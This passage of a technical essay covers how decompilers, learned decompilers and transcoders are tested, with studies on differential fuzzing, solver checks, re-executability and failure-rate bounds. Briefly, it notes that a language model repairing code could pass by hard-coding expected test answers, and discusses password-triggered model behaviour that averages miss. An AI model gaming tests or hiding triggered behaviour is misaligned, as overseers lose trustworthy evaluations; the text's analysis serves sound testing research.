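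EMI varies the program and keeps the inputs fixed. To test their research decompiler, dewolf, Enders, Behner and colleagues (2022), in *dewolf*, kept the program fixed and varied the inputs. They used a tool called Nezha to search for arguments on which a function and its recompiled version behave differently. This is a form of fuzzing, which means testing with large numbers of automatically generated inputs, and is called differential fuzzing because it compares two versions. They had earlier run dewolf on Csmith programs without comparing behaviour, which was useful at the beginning but missed subtler errors in meaning.

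Their example is a short function that returns a 16-bit unsigned number. For the argument 69,794,316, the original returns 64,012, but the recompiled version returns 4,294,965,772. Both results are −1,524 when read as signed integers, the first at 16 bits and the second at 32. The decompiler, dewolf, had printed the return type as `unsigned long` and a cast as `unsigned int` where it needed `unsigned short`.

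Enders and colleagues restricted the method to functions that make no calls and use no global variables, structs or unions. The method increased their confidence in dewolf's handling of arithmetic and types, but could not check how dewolf recovers structs and unions or handles argument passing.

### Using a solver to compare functions

Zou, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *D-Helix*, use a solver to search for inputs on which the original and decompiled functions differ, instead of running both on samples. Their system works on one function at a time and does not need the source code:

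1. Lift the binary into the decompiler's intermediate language, and then decompile the function to C.
2. Put the C function in its own file and try to compile it. Use the compiler's error messages to repair undefined variables and mismatched types, and try again up to ten times.
3. Run both the lifted and the recompiled function symbolically. In symbolic execution, the argument is an unknown such as $a$ instead of a number, and the tool follows each branch and records the condition for taking it. The result is a formula for the return value.
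4. Give both formulas to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. State that the arguments are equal and the return values differ, and see if the solver can find a case.
5. If it can, switch the decompiler's rules on and off until the difference disappears.

Suppose the original function returns 1 when a one-byte argument $a$ is 7 or 15 and returns 0 otherwise. The decompiled version returns 1 when `(a & 0xf7) == 7`. The mask ignores the single bit in which 7 and 15 differ, so the solver finds no value for which the two functions return different results. If the decompiler had printed `0xff` as the mask, the solver would produce the counterexample $a = 15$. Random testing would also find this counterexample, since $a$ has only 256 possible values, but it might never find one bad value among the four billion that a 32-bit argument can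 take.

Zou and colleagues applied D-Helix to 2,004 binaries and object files from Linux projects, including curl, OpenSSL and FFmpeg. They report 4,515 incorrectly decompiled functions among about 93,000 from Ghidra and angr, another open-source decompiler. The 93,000 is not the right denominator, though, because D-Helix could compare only some of those functions:

| | Ghidra | angr |
|---|---|---|
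| Functions decompiled | about 55,400 | about 37,600 |
| Recompiled after repairs | 40,129 | 16,910 |
| Compared by the solver | 36,628 | 15,877 |
| Judged incorrect | 443 | 4,071 |
| Incorrect, as a share of those compared | 1.2% | 25.6% |

(The two counts of incorrect functions add up to 4,514, one fewer than the reported total.) About 5% of all the decompiled functions failed, or 8.6% of those compared. Neither average is representative of either tool, because angr produced nine-tenths of the failures. In a sample of 500 of these failures, 30% of the functions had no body, only a name and an empty pair of braces, which a reader would notice immediately.

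Ghidra's 1.2% error rate also leaves out errors that D-Helix can't detect. D-Helix uses the lifted code as its reference, so it can't detect mistakes in disassembly or lifting. It compares return values, so a function could write the wrong data to memory and still pass. It does not support floating-point arithmetic. If a function takes longer than two minutes to explore, D-Helix follows each branch at most twice, so it could miss an error on the third pass through a loop.

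D-Helix analyses each function alone, so it also has to approximate calls to other functions. It assumes that a call returns the sum of the lowest bytes of its arguments. This preserves some connection between the arguments and the result, but a sum doesn't depend on order, so the approximation couldn't be used to detect that a decompiler had swapped two arguments.

Zou and colleagues checked 200 verdicts by hand for each decompiler, half of them to look for missed errors, and report F1 scores (a combined measure of false alarms and missed errors) of around 97% on average. A hundred functions are too few to measure a low miss rate. If D-Helix had missed errors in just 1% of the Ghidra functions it passed, there would be about 360 more faulty functions, nearly as many as it found. A pass from D-Helix is good evidence that a particular function was decompiled correctly, but it isn't a proof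 of equivalence, which needs a method that accounts for every path.

### Finding the faulty rule

Decompilers use heuristic rules to fill in what compilation removed. Zou and colleagues counted 151 such rules in Ghidra. Testing every combination would take $2^{151}$ runs, so D-Helix first tries combinations that fixed earlier functions, then switches one rule at a time, then pairs. This search repaired 72 of Ghidra's 443 incorrect functions. It repaired none of angr's because the causes of those errors lay outside the existing rules.

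One of the repairs involved a program that read a character and checked whether it was less than 128. Ghidra printed a comparison with −128. The error took four steps:

1. The lifter produced the condition `128 <= x`.
2. A rule for tidying comparisons rewrote it as `127 < x`.
3. Another rule shortened the constant from 32 bits to 8, which was harmless because 127 fits in a signed byte.
4. A readability pass reversed the condition and changed the constant back to 128. That doesn't fit in a signed byte, so Ghidra printed −128.

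On x86, where a plain `char` is normally signed, the original condition is always true and the decompiled one is always false. Disabling either of the two rules removes the error. Neither rule is obviously wrong when tested alone, which helps explain why unit tests of individual rules missed the error.

Another 26 repairs came from making Ghidra ignore debugging information in the binary. Compilers sometimes record this information incorrectly, and Ghidra sometimes matches it to the wrong function, so it can cause errors even though it should make decompilation easier. A further 11 repairs came from turning on an analysis of function arguments that Ghidra leaves off by default because it roughly triples decompilation time. An analyst who depends on one important function can do a simple version of this by hand, by decompiling the function again with different settings. If the two versions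 behave differently, at least one is wrong.

### Varying the compiler and file format

DecFuzzer used one compiler with optimisation off. *Bin2Wrong* (Yang and Nagy, 2025) varies the source program, the compiler, its settings and the file format together. Each test case is a string of bytes. The first byte selects one of six compilers, the next 2,047 turn its optimisation options on or off, and the rest is a C program. The standard fuzzing tool AFL++ can alter any part of the string, so one change might replace a loop condition and another might switch from GCC to Microsoft's compiler. The six compilers have 5,183 optimisation options in total and produce files for Linux, Windows and macOS.

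Every Bin2Wrong test program is self-contained and takes no input. It copies its local variables into global ones and prints a checksum. Bin2Wrong decompiles the binary, repairs simple syntax errors, recompiles it and compares the checksums. The repairs raised the share of outputs that recompile from 11.6% to 47.8%, so more than half still could not be compared.

Yang and Nagy found 48 bugs across seven decompilers, and developers confirmed 30 of them. The other 18 are in RetDec and Relyze, whose developers didn't reply, so the lack of confirmation doesn't suggest those reports were wrong. In the same experiment, a competing tool, Cornucopia, found ten bugs and DecFuzzer found none.

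Of the 48 bugs, 33 came from errors in data (types, constants, variables and arguments), ten from errors in expressions, and five from errors in control flow. For example, among the data errors, three decompilers printed the floating-point number 1.0 as the integer `0x3FF0000000000000`, which has the same bits but is about 4.6 quintillion. Reko reversed the arguments of a function in Linux and macOS binaries but not in Windows ones, because the systems pass arguments in different registers.

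The most serious control-flow bug was in Binary Ninja, a commercial decompiler. A `switch` statement runs the one case that matches a variable. Binary Ninja rewrote it as a series of `if` statements that each tested the variable again. When the case for 0 set the variable to 5, a later test for values above 2 succeeded, and the default case ran too. The developers rated the bug high severity and redesigned the part of the decompiler that recovers control flow.

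Yang and Nagy attribute their results to varying the source, compiler and options together. In their measurements, this produced the most diverse binaries and reached the most decompiler code. But they did not repeat the bug count with each kind of variation removed, so their evidence for this explanation is weaker than their evidence that the bugs exist. Of the 48 bugs, 44 need no particular optimisation option. Many involve the `switch` statements, strings and floating-point numbers that DecFuzzer never generates, so richer source programs may account for much of the improvement.

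Some bugs depend on the compiler or its options. Four appeared only in binaries from GCC. In another, optimisation changed a loop that counted up to 11 into one that counted down to −11, and Binary Ninja printed the optimised loop, leaving the variable with the wrong sign.

Data errors also dominate in the Ghidra results from Zou and colleagues, where wrong types and record layouts account for 352 of the 443 incorrect functions. Among the 512 angr functions they classified, control-flow errors were the largest group, at 204. In one example, a lookup function should return the entry matching a search term, but angr dropped the check on the comparison's result, so the decompiled function returned the first entry whatever the term was. An analyst reading decompiled C should therefore be especially suspicious of types, constants, field offsets and argument lists, though the weak points differ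 between tools.

A test can also target control flow alone. Abusabha and Hwang describe FuzzFlesh, which turns a randomly generated control-flow graph into a program and checks whether the recompiled output follows the expected path through the graph. Because it works from the graph rather than C source, it can produce Java bytecode, .NET assembly and x86-64 machine code. It does little to test whether the decompiler got the data right.

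### A similar test for transcoders

A neural network can also be changed without affecting its behaviour. The software work suggests that such changes could be used to test transcoders, but it is unclear whether anyone has published such a test. A related requirement, implementation invariance, applies to methods that attribute a network's output to parts of its input. These methods should give the same attributions for any two networks that compute the same function.

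Take an MLP that computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}.$$

The tester can *reorder the neurons*. If $P$ is a matrix that shuffles them, replacing $W_{\text{in}}$ with $PW_{\text{in}}$, $b_{\text{in}}$ with $Pb_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ with $W_{\text{out}}P^{\top}$ gives the same output for every input. The tester can also *rescale a neuron*. Doubling its incoming weights and bias doubles its activation, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the effect. For example, a neuron with an activation of 3 and an outgoing weight of 2 contributes 3 × 2 = 6 before the change and 6 × 1 = 6 after. Many current models use gated MLPs, which multiply two parts together to get each activation. In these models, the tester can rescale the linear part in the same way.

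A standard transcoder should pass both tests automatically, because it learns only from the MLP's inputs and outputs, which these changes don't affect. Passing is therefore not evidence that its features are right. If the tester retrains the transcoder with the same data and random seed, any difference beyond rounding error points to a fault in the training code.

The tests are more informative for methods that depend on the MLP's internals. The neuron-pruning method in the previous section keeps the most active neurons on each token. If "most active" means the largest activation, rescaling can change which neurons it keeps, even though the network behaves exactly as before. The explanation would then depend partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. Ranking neurons by the size of their contribution to the output would avoid this.

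To test a transcoder harder, a tester could *rotate the residual stream*: multiply every vector in it by the same rotation matrix and adjust all the weights that read from or write to it. In models whose normalisation only divides a vector by its overall size, this leaves the predictions unchanged if the tester first folds the normalisation's learned scales into the neighbouring weights. The transcoder now receives different numbers, but its encoder and decoder vectors could rotate with them, giving exactly the same features, reconstruction error and sparsity. If training on the rotated network finds different features, the difference comes from the training procedure, not the network's computation. Transcoders also vary between training seeds, so the tester would need to check that rotation changes the features by more than a new seed does.

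In a ReLU network, the closest match to EMI would be to delete neurons that output zero at every token of a chosen set of prompts, which leaves the predictions on those prompts unchanged. The tester would then train new transcoders on the edited network and compare the explanations for the same prompts before and after the edit. The result would be harder to interpret than a compiler test. A compiler must translate each program correctly, whereas a transcoder divides a limited number of features among all its training text. Because the deletion changes how the network handles some of that text, a changed explanation might reflect a reasonable new division of features. Reordering and rotation don't have this problem because they preserve the network's behaviour on every input.

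A transcoder that passes all of these tests could still be consistently wrong. There is no source code to check it against, so the tests can show that an explanation depends on something irrelevant, but not that a stable explanation is correct.

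## Judging code from a learned decompiler

When a conventional decompiler makes a mistake, a developer can often trace it to a particular rule and fix that rule. A learned decompiler uses a neural network instead of such rules. It predicts the source code a programmer is likely to have written, so its mistakes tend to look like ordinary, well-written code.

### How a neural network predicts source code

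To train a learned decompiler, researchers compile a large collection of programs and pair each function's assembly (machine code in readable form) with its source code. Some systems translate the assembly directly. Others, called refinement systems, rewrite the output of a conventional decompiler such as Ghidra as cleaner C.

Both kinds write the code one token at a time. Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, give the training loss for LLM4Decompile, a well-known family of these models:

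$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x).$$

Here $x$ is the assembly or the conventional decompiler's output, and $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the real source. The loss is low when the network assigns high probability to each source token, given the correct tokens before it. The loss doesn't depend on what the code does when it runs.

Suppose a function has 100 tokens. For 99 of them, the network gives the right token a probability of 0.9. The other token is a constant, and the network gives 0.4 to the right number and 0.6 to a wrong one. The constant adds only 0.9 to a total loss of about 11.3, but if the network always prints its most likely token, it prints the wrong number. The loss would be the same if the uncertain token were a variable name, where a different choice might be harmless. The network also predicts later tokens from what it has already printed,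 so the rest of the function may fit the mistake and make it harder to notice.

### From Coda to LLM4Decompile

Abusabha and Hwang recount that the first modern neural decompiler, from 2018, translated short pieces of assembly into C but made mistakes on longer ones. In 2019, Fu, Chen and colleagues introduced Coda in *A Neural-based Program Decompiler*. Coda wrote a draft, and a second network identified likely errors in it. Coda then tried a correction, compiled the result, and kept the correction only if the new machine code matched the original at least as closely as the previous version had.

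Fu and colleagues report an average program accuracy of 82%, compared with 12% for a simpler translation network and 0% for commercial decompilers. They count decompilation as successful when the recovered source compiles to the same machine code, so the 0% doesn't mean that commercial decompilers got the behaviour of every program wrong. They acknowledge that tools such as Hex-Rays aim to preserve behaviour.

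*LLM4Decompile* (2024) started from language models already trained to write code, and helped make running the output a standard test. Ghidra's outputs passed the paper's tests 20.1% of the time, a low score partly because they aren't designed to be recompiled. A refinement model with 6.7 billion parameters raised the pass rate by 160%, to about 52%.

### Re-executability and text similarity

Re-executability is the share of decompiled functions that compile and pass a set of tests. *CoDe-R* (2026) writes it as

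$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\big(\text{Exec}(C_i, T_i)\big),$$

where $C_i$ is the code generated for function $i$, $T_i$ is its tests, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the code compiles and passes and 0 otherwise. A pass shows equivalence modulo inputs, so the score depends on how thorough the tests are.

Researchers also report edit similarity, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn the output into the original source, divides by the length of the longer text, and subtracts the result from 1. This can be a poor guide to behaviour. Liu and colleagues give the example of `decode6`, a function from ExeBench, a public collection of C functions with tests. It converts an index into a position on a grid divided into bands six columns wide, with a narrower band at the end:

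```c
void decode6(long v, long width, long height, long *x, long *y) {
    long w, D = 6;
    long col = v / (height * 6);
    long maxcol = (width - 4) / 6;
    if (col >= maxcol) {
        col = maxcol;
        D = width - maxcol * 6;
    }
    w = v - col * height * 6;
    *x = col * 6 + w % D;
    *y = height - 1 - w / D;
}
```

SK2Decompile, a refinement system, used one variable for both the fixed width, 6, and the adjustable width, `D`. With the original names and layout restored, only two characters differ from the original code, because `6` becomes `D` in the lines that set `w` and `*x`, and the edit similarity is above 99%. But for an index of 100 on a grid 16 wide and 8 high, the original gives the position (12, 6), while the altered version gives (8, −2), which is off the grid. SK2Decompile's actual output also renamed the variables, which lowers the edit similarity but doesn't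 affect behaviour.

Both SK2Decompile and LLM4Decompile passed all ten of ExeBench's tests for this function. None of the tests reaches the narrow final band, so `D` is 6 in all of them. LLM4Decompile made a different mistake, replacing a division in the condition with a multiplication that overflows on very large grids. On 100 newly generated inputs, SK2Decompile's version matched the original 70 times and LLM4Decompile's 66 times. The unrefined output of Ghidra and Hex-Rays matched every time.

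Liu and colleagues looked for such cases in four public test collections by generating new inputs from the original function and comparing return values, memory writes and global variables. Three of the collections come with tests, and of the 12,133 outputs that passed all of them, 4.9% behaved differently from the original on at least one new input. This is a minimum, since other inputs might reveal more differences. Of the outputs that differed, 77% gave a wrong result without crashing.

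### Scores in 2025 and 2026

*Decompile-Bench* (2025) retrained an LLM4Decompile model on functions from real projects and reached re-executability of 20.9% and 24.9% on two sets of short programming exercises. *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight configurations of learned decompilers on 500 ExeBench functions. The functions were compiled for nine processor architectures at five optimisation settings, with and without symbols (the names stored in a binary). Average re-executability ranged from 3% for Nova, which reads assembly, to 58% for Agent4Decompile, which repairs a conventional decompiler's output using feedback from compiling and running it. The two studies used different functions, so their scores don't show how much learned decompilers improved in a year.

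Agent4Decompile had the highest re-executability in that comparison but an edit similarity of only 0.25. SK2Decompile had the highest edit similarity, 0.42, and a re-executability of 33%. Ranking the systems by edit similarity would therefore put SK2Decompile first, even though it passed far fewer tests than Agent4Decompile.

These scores are for C. Kohli and colleagues asked a general-purpose model to recover programs in their original language, and allowed one round of corrections based on compiler errors. The recovered code passed for 59% of C functions but only 1% of Rust functions. Most of the Rust code compiled, but the test program couldn't call it because its parameters or return type were wrong.

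Sometimes a decompiler scores low partly because of flaws in the benchmark. *ExeBench-FHD* (2026) notes that ExeBench gives a decompiler the function's assembly without the stored constants and calling code found in a real binary. Adding the missing data raised the re-executability of code from GPT 6 Sol, a general-purpose model, by up to 26.5% on functions that read stored constants.

Liu and colleagues also tested 291 functions from real GitHub libraries. Ghidra's output compiled for 75% of them and matched the original on every generated input for 74%. After LLM4Decompile refined that output, 90% of the 291 functions compiled but only 62% matched, so refinement must have broken some that had matched before. DeGPT, which makes smaller edits to Ghidra's output, lowered the match rate less, to 69%.

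They found a more serious problem when they tested 287 functions with known vulnerabilities. In 25 of them, an input that crashed the original did not crash LLM4Decompile's version, so someone testing that version could conclude that the program was safe. Ghidra's output had no such cases, but only 85 of its functions compiled, compared with 183 of LLM4Decompile's.

### Readability and correctness in DecompileBench

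Gao and colleagues compared learned and conventional decompilers by substituting decompiled functions into working programs, and separately rated the code's readability. The general-purpose models, such as GPT-4o, refined the output of Hex-Rays. MLM was built for decompilation.

| Decompiler | Recompiled | Same branch behaviour | Failures among recompiled functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex-Rays | 58.3% | 41.8% | 28% |
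| GPT-4o | 55.9% | 34.6% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.3% | 32.9% | 41% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.2% | 25.4% | 56% |
| MLM | 31.9% | 20.0% | 37% |
| LLM4Decompile | 26.4% | 16.4% | 38% |

GPT-4o-mini's output recompiled almost as often as Hex-Rays's, but more than half of what recompiled behaved differently from the original. In one case, GPT-4o-mini replaced a call to `xmlSAX2ErrMemory` with a call to `handle_xml_memory_error`, a plausible name for a function that didn't exist. The compiler gave only a warning because the code was going into a shared library, and the call failed when the program ran.

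Gao and colleagues summarise the result as 52.2% lower correctness for learned decompilers, but that figure is the relative difference between one model, MLM, and Hex-Rays, not an average. GPT-4o was 17% below Hex-Rays, and LLM4Decompile was 61% below. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the table is better evidence that code can compile without behaving correctly than of what current models can do.

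To measure readability, the language model Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B compared pairs of outputs on 12 criteria, such as clear control flow and meaningful names. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. MLM scored 1581 and Hex-Rays 1162, so under the standard Elo formula MLM would be expected to win about 92% of comparisons between them. Two human experts also rated samples, with good agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.778, where 1 is perfect), but they rated only 30, which is a small check on the ratings. Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B was also one of the models being compared, so it could have favoured its own output.

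Gao and colleagues recommend conventional decompilers when reliability is critical and learned ones when an analyst needs to understand code quickly, as in malware detection. But malware analysis often depends on exact details too. A wrong constant in a decryption routine could prevent the analyst from recovering the hidden data. It seems safer to use the learned decompiler's output for an overview, and to check any constant, condition or type that matters against the conventional output or the binary.

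### Repairing decompiled code with tests

Huang, Liu and Chi (2026), in *Recompilation Is Not Enough*, used test results to repair whole programs. They worked on 104 programs from GNU Coreutils, a collection of basic command-line tools, in three stages:

1. Fixed rules and a language model repair the decompiled C, using error messages from the compiler and linker, until it builds. The target is three rounds, with some recorded extensions.
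2. The new program has to pass quick checks that it starts and handles basic commands, along with selected tests from the official Coreutils suite.
3. If it fails, fixed rules or the language model get a short summary of the differences and try again, for at most three rounds.

In the end, 91 programs (87.5%) recompiled and passed the tests, 9 did not recompile, and 4 recompiled but failed the tests. If compiling had been the only criterion, those four would have counted as successes. The tests also caught problems earlier. The first rebuilt version of `cut`, which extracts columns from text, passed the quick checks but only two of its five official tests. It passed all five after two more rounds of repair.

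The tests that decided whether a program passed also guided its repair, so the 87.5% doesn't measure performance on unseen tests. A language model could pass them by hard-coding the expected answers. Huang and colleagues checked for known forms of this, such as code that recognises a particular test, and did not give the model complete expected outputs. These precautions make hard-coding less likely, but don't show that a repair works for other inputs. Huang and colleagues also withheld the Coreutils source code, but it has been public for decades and may have been in the model's training data. Withholding some of the official tests until after the repair would help with the reuse of tests, but not with possible training on the source code.

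### How transcoders are similar and different

Transcoders are learned approximations too, and their training rewards closeness and sparsity instead of correctness. The comparison with learned decompilers is an inference, but the loss function makes the similarity concrete. Take a single feature whose decoder vector has length 1, and suppose that the MLP's true output in that direction is $c$ on some token. If the feature's activation is $a$, its part of the loss with the simple sparsity penalty is

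$$(c - a)^2 + \lambda_1 a.$$

This is smallest when $a = c - \lambda_1/2$, or when $a = 0$ if $c - \lambda_1/2$ is negative. With $\lambda_1 = 1$, a true contribution of 3 becomes 2.5, and a contribution of 0.4 becomes 0. A transcoder can therefore minimise its loss and still leave out a weak contribution that determines the next token. Penalties that level off, like the one for the cross-layer transcoder described earlier, shrink strong contributions less, but dropping weak ones can still lower the loss.

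A transcoder's output is numerical, so a tester can subtract it from the MLP's output to get the exact error on any input they run. They can then add that error back in, as the local replacement model does. If a decompiled C function has a reversed condition, the tester has no similar error term to add back.

Learned decompilers and transcoders also differ in their training data. A learned decompiler is trained on other programs and may never have seen the one it has to translate, so it can fill gaps with whatever similar programs usually contain. A held-out test therefore needs new programs as well as new inputs. A transcoder is trained on the network it will describe, so it can't copy patterns from other networks, but it can memorise text that recurs in its training data. Its held-out test needs new text run through the same network.

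### Questions about the test data

A reviewer should ask whether *any of the tests were held out*, meaning nobody used them to train, select or repair the reconstruction. For a transcoder, text used to choose the sparsity setting doesn't count as held out. If researchers adjust a transcoder to reduce KL divergence, they should measure KL divergence on new text and also report a measure they didn't optimise.

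*The amount of feedback and the number of attempts* also affect a decompiler's score. In the C experiment by Kohli and colleagues, one round of compiler errors raised re-executability from 47% to 59%. Learned decompilers can also give different answers each time they run. *Evaluating Neural Decompilation of Dart AOT Binaries* (Abualazm, Aboelhassan and Wassal, 2026) tested one model with five random seeds on programs in Dart, a language used for mobile apps. The model solved 4.8 tasks per run on average and 15 at least once, but only one task in every run. A score that counts the best of several attempts can therefore be much higher than an analyst should expect from a single attempt.

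The reviewer also needs to know whether the test material was in the training data. ExeBench is older than the training cutoff of every model Kohli and colleagues used. They say their focus is on comparing methods, but leaked answers could distort a comparison if some models memorized more of them than others. *Decompile-Bench* includes a test set from newly created GitHub repositories to reduce this risk, though newer models may since have trained on those repositories too.

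Even a new program can contain clues that let a decompiler rely less on the instructions. When Abualazm and colleagues removed descriptive names and related clues but kept the types and instructions, the number of tasks solved fell from 42 to 7 out of 154. An analyst can't count on such names in malware. Kohli and colleagues found that removing symbols from C programs made little difference to the best systems they tested, so the size of the effect depends on the system and its other inputs.

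To check for memorised code, a tester could change a constant or reverse a condition in a well-known function, compile it, and see whether the decompiler reproduces the change or prints the original. For a transcoder, the tester can search the training data for exact or near copies of the evaluation prompts and measure the error separately on prompts without a match.

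## Choosing test inputs beyond the typical ones

A test set can be entirely new to a reconstruction and still contain nothing unusual. Programs and networks can both have behaviour that only a rare input triggers. Take a C function that sets a user's access level:

```c
int access_level(int month, int day, unsigned key, int level) {
    if (key == 0x5EC2E7A1)
        return 9;
    if (month == 2 && day == 29)
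        level = 0;
    return level;
}
```

The function normally returns the level it receives. One secret key gives the highest level, 9, and on 29 February everyone else gets 0. Suppose a decompiler lost both conditions and printed only `return level;`. A tester who tried 10,000 random keys on an ordinary day would almost certainly see no difference, since the chance that any of them is the secret key is about one in 430,000.

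### Statement and branch coverage

Testers use coverage to see which parts of a program their tests have run. Statement coverage is the share of statements that ran. Branch coverage is the share of condition outcomes that occurred, where each condition has two possible outcomes, true and false. An ordinary call to `access_level` runs three of its five statements and produces two of its four outcomes. A call with the secret key and a call on 29 February together run all five statements but produce only three of the four outcomes, because the date condition is never false.

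The tester has to measure coverage on the original. The faulty reconstruction is missing branches, so a single call covers all of it. On the original binary, the same call leaves some instructions unexecuted, so the tester knows where to look. In the `decode6` example, branch coverage of the original would have shown that ExeBench's ten tests never entered the narrow final band.

Full coverage is still weak evidence. Clang's binary for adding up whole numbers has no loop, so one positive input runs nearly all of it. A reconstruction that overflows for inputs of 46,342 or more would pass a test with a smaller input. Branch coverage also doesn't measure which combinations of outcomes were tested. Two tests can produce both outcomes of each of 20 independent conditions, but those outcomes can combine in $2^{20}$ ways, about a million.

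### Reaching code that ordinary inputs miss

Coverage-guided fuzzing searches for inputs that make a program run new code. The fuzzer randomly alters a few starting inputs, keeps any altered input that makes the program take a new branch, and alters it further. In a program that reads image files, one change might produce a file with an unusual colour format, and a further change might damage that file's colour table, so that the program runs the code for handling the damage.

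This works best when the fuzzer can make progress in small steps. A key with three correct bytes out of four takes the same branch in `access_level` as any other wrong key, so a random search needs about 4.3 billion tries on average. Some fuzzers split the comparison into four one-byte comparisons, which take about 256 tries each, or roughly 1,000 in all. Splitting doesn't help if the program compares a cryptographic hash of the key, because a nearly correct key has a completely different hash.

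Symbolic execution, which D-Helix uses to compare functions, can find the key in `access_level` directly by giving the solver the condition for entering the branch. *Automatically Assessing Vulnerabilities Discovered by Compositional Analysis* (2018) notes that symbolic execution and related methods have solved complex conditions for edge cases where random testing failed.

The main obstacle is path explosion. As *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2016) explains, the tool may have to follow both sides of every branch, so the number of paths can grow exponentially. Thirty independent conditions give about a billion paths. Loops and function calls are the main causes. If a loop reads numbers until one isn't positive, each possible count of repetitions is a separate path, and there may be no limit to how many there are.

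A single condition can also be too hard for the solver, as with the hashed key. *On Benchmarking the Capability of Symbolic Execution Tools with Logic Bombs* (2017) separates the two difficulties. Too many paths use up time and memory, while faulty reasoning about a condition produces a wrong test input, which the tester can catch by running the original on it. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) still describes path explosion and constraint solving as the field's most pressing problems.

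### How many clean tests a failure rate needs

Fuzzing and symbolic execution can find a failure, but they don't show how often failures occur in use. Estimating the failure rate requires a random sample. If a reconstruction fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs, the chance that $n$ independent tests all pass is $(1-p)^n$. With a failure rate of 10%, five tests all pass 59% of the time, as *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) calculates, so five passing tests are poor evidence of a low failure rate.

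To get a 95% upper bound, find the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Running 300 tests without a failure bounds the failure rate at about 1%, and a bound of one in a million needs about three million such tests. For one in a billion, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) gives a figure of three billion.

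The bound holds only for the distribution the tester sampled. For software, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) states that each test case must be as likely in testing as in real operation. For example, a million tests without a failure on news articles give no bound for chat prompts.

The tests also have to be independent. Suppose a tester writes 30 prompt templates and fills in each with ten different names. If the name doesn't affect whether the replacement model fails, the 300 prompts amount to only 30 tests, and the bound is about 10% instead of 1%.

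Some numerical error is normal in a replacement model, so the tester must also decide what counts as a failure, such as a change in the top token or a KL divergence above a stated limit. When some tests fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is higher than $3/n$. Mao and colleagues reported two mismatches in 150 prompts, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, even if we treat their templated prompts as independent.

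Proof can reduce the number of tests. If a tester proves that a program is correct except on a region containing a fraction $w$ of its inputs, only that region needs sampling. To bound the overall failure rate at $\tau$, the tester needs about

$$n = \frac{3w}{\tau}$$

clean tests inside it. With $w$ at one in a thousand, a bound of one in a billion takes three million tests instead of three billion.

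Ray and Thakkar built a tool, DiSE, that divides its work between proof and sampling. On 126 small programs from a verification contest, it found the exact rate for 59, which sampling alone never did. But sampling alone gave narrower intervals, with a median margin of 0.0005 compared with DiSE's 0.0030. Ray and Thakkar also excluded 158 programs for using pointers, floating-point numbers or other features that DiSE doesn't support. Decompiled C is usually full of pointers, so DiSE would be of little use for most of it.

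### Why averages hide rare triggers

Suppose a replacement model omits a behaviour that one input in a million triggers. Even if the model is wrong on every such input, its average agreement falls by at most 0.0001 percentage points, for example from 98.7% to 98.6999%. A random sample of 10,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of containing such an input.

KL divergence has no upper limit, so a single bad prediction can count for more. But even a very large divergence of 20 adds only 0.00002 to the average if it occurs once in a million predictions. That is a twentieth of the 0.0004 average that Mao and colleagues reported. Similarly, during training, learning a feature that matters on one token in a million barely lowers the average loss, so a transcoder with a limited number of features may never learn it.

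An attacker who knows the trigger can use it every time, so its rarity in ordinary text offers no protection. Even without an attacker, rare behaviour can occur many times in deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-million behaviour occurs about 1,000 times.

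One proposed method predicts some rare behaviour from a small sample. For each query, it measures the probability $p$ that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, even if the model usually refuses. It converts this probability to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of their rarity, fits a straight line to them, and extends the line. In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has a probability of 1.1% and the worst in 1,000 has 5.0%. The line predicts 13% for the worst in 10,000 and 26% for the worst in 100,000.

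Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. A tester could try the same with a replacement model by recording the KL divergence on each prompt and extrapolating from the largest values, although this would be a new use of the method. It would work only for errors that get worse gradually. If a model behaves normally unless the prompt contains an exact password, the tester could not predict that failure from the largest errors on other prompts.

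### Fidelity on text unlike the training data

Researchers usually measure fidelity on text similar to the training data. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, holds out a billion tokens for evaluation, but they all come from the same distribution as the training data.

Safety research often applies these tools to text and models other than those they were trained on. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's base model, using documents from its pretraining data, then applied it to chat conversations with versions of the model that had been trained further. Both the text and the model had changed, so a good score on the original documents wouldn't show how well the autoencoder reconstructs the model's activations in those conversations.

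Which of two reconstructions scores better can depend on the prompts. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares a new kind of autoencoder with a standard one in three matched pairs, inserting each into GPT-2, a small, old language model. On 2,048 passages of web text, the new kind had a 1% to 3% lower KL divergence, which is better. On 2,048 prompts that test whether the model can work out which of two people receives something, GPT-2 was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate with the new kind than with the standard one. The differences are small, but a tester who used only web text would choose the worse autoencoder for this task.

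In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested transcoders and sparse autoencoders on three kinds of unfamiliar text: web pages from after the model's training, company financial filings, and prompts designed to make a model hallucinate. The table shows how much the model's average loss changed, in either direction, after they substituted the reconstruction.

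| | Newer web text | Financial filings | Hallucination prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.0281 | 0.0201 | 0.0473 |
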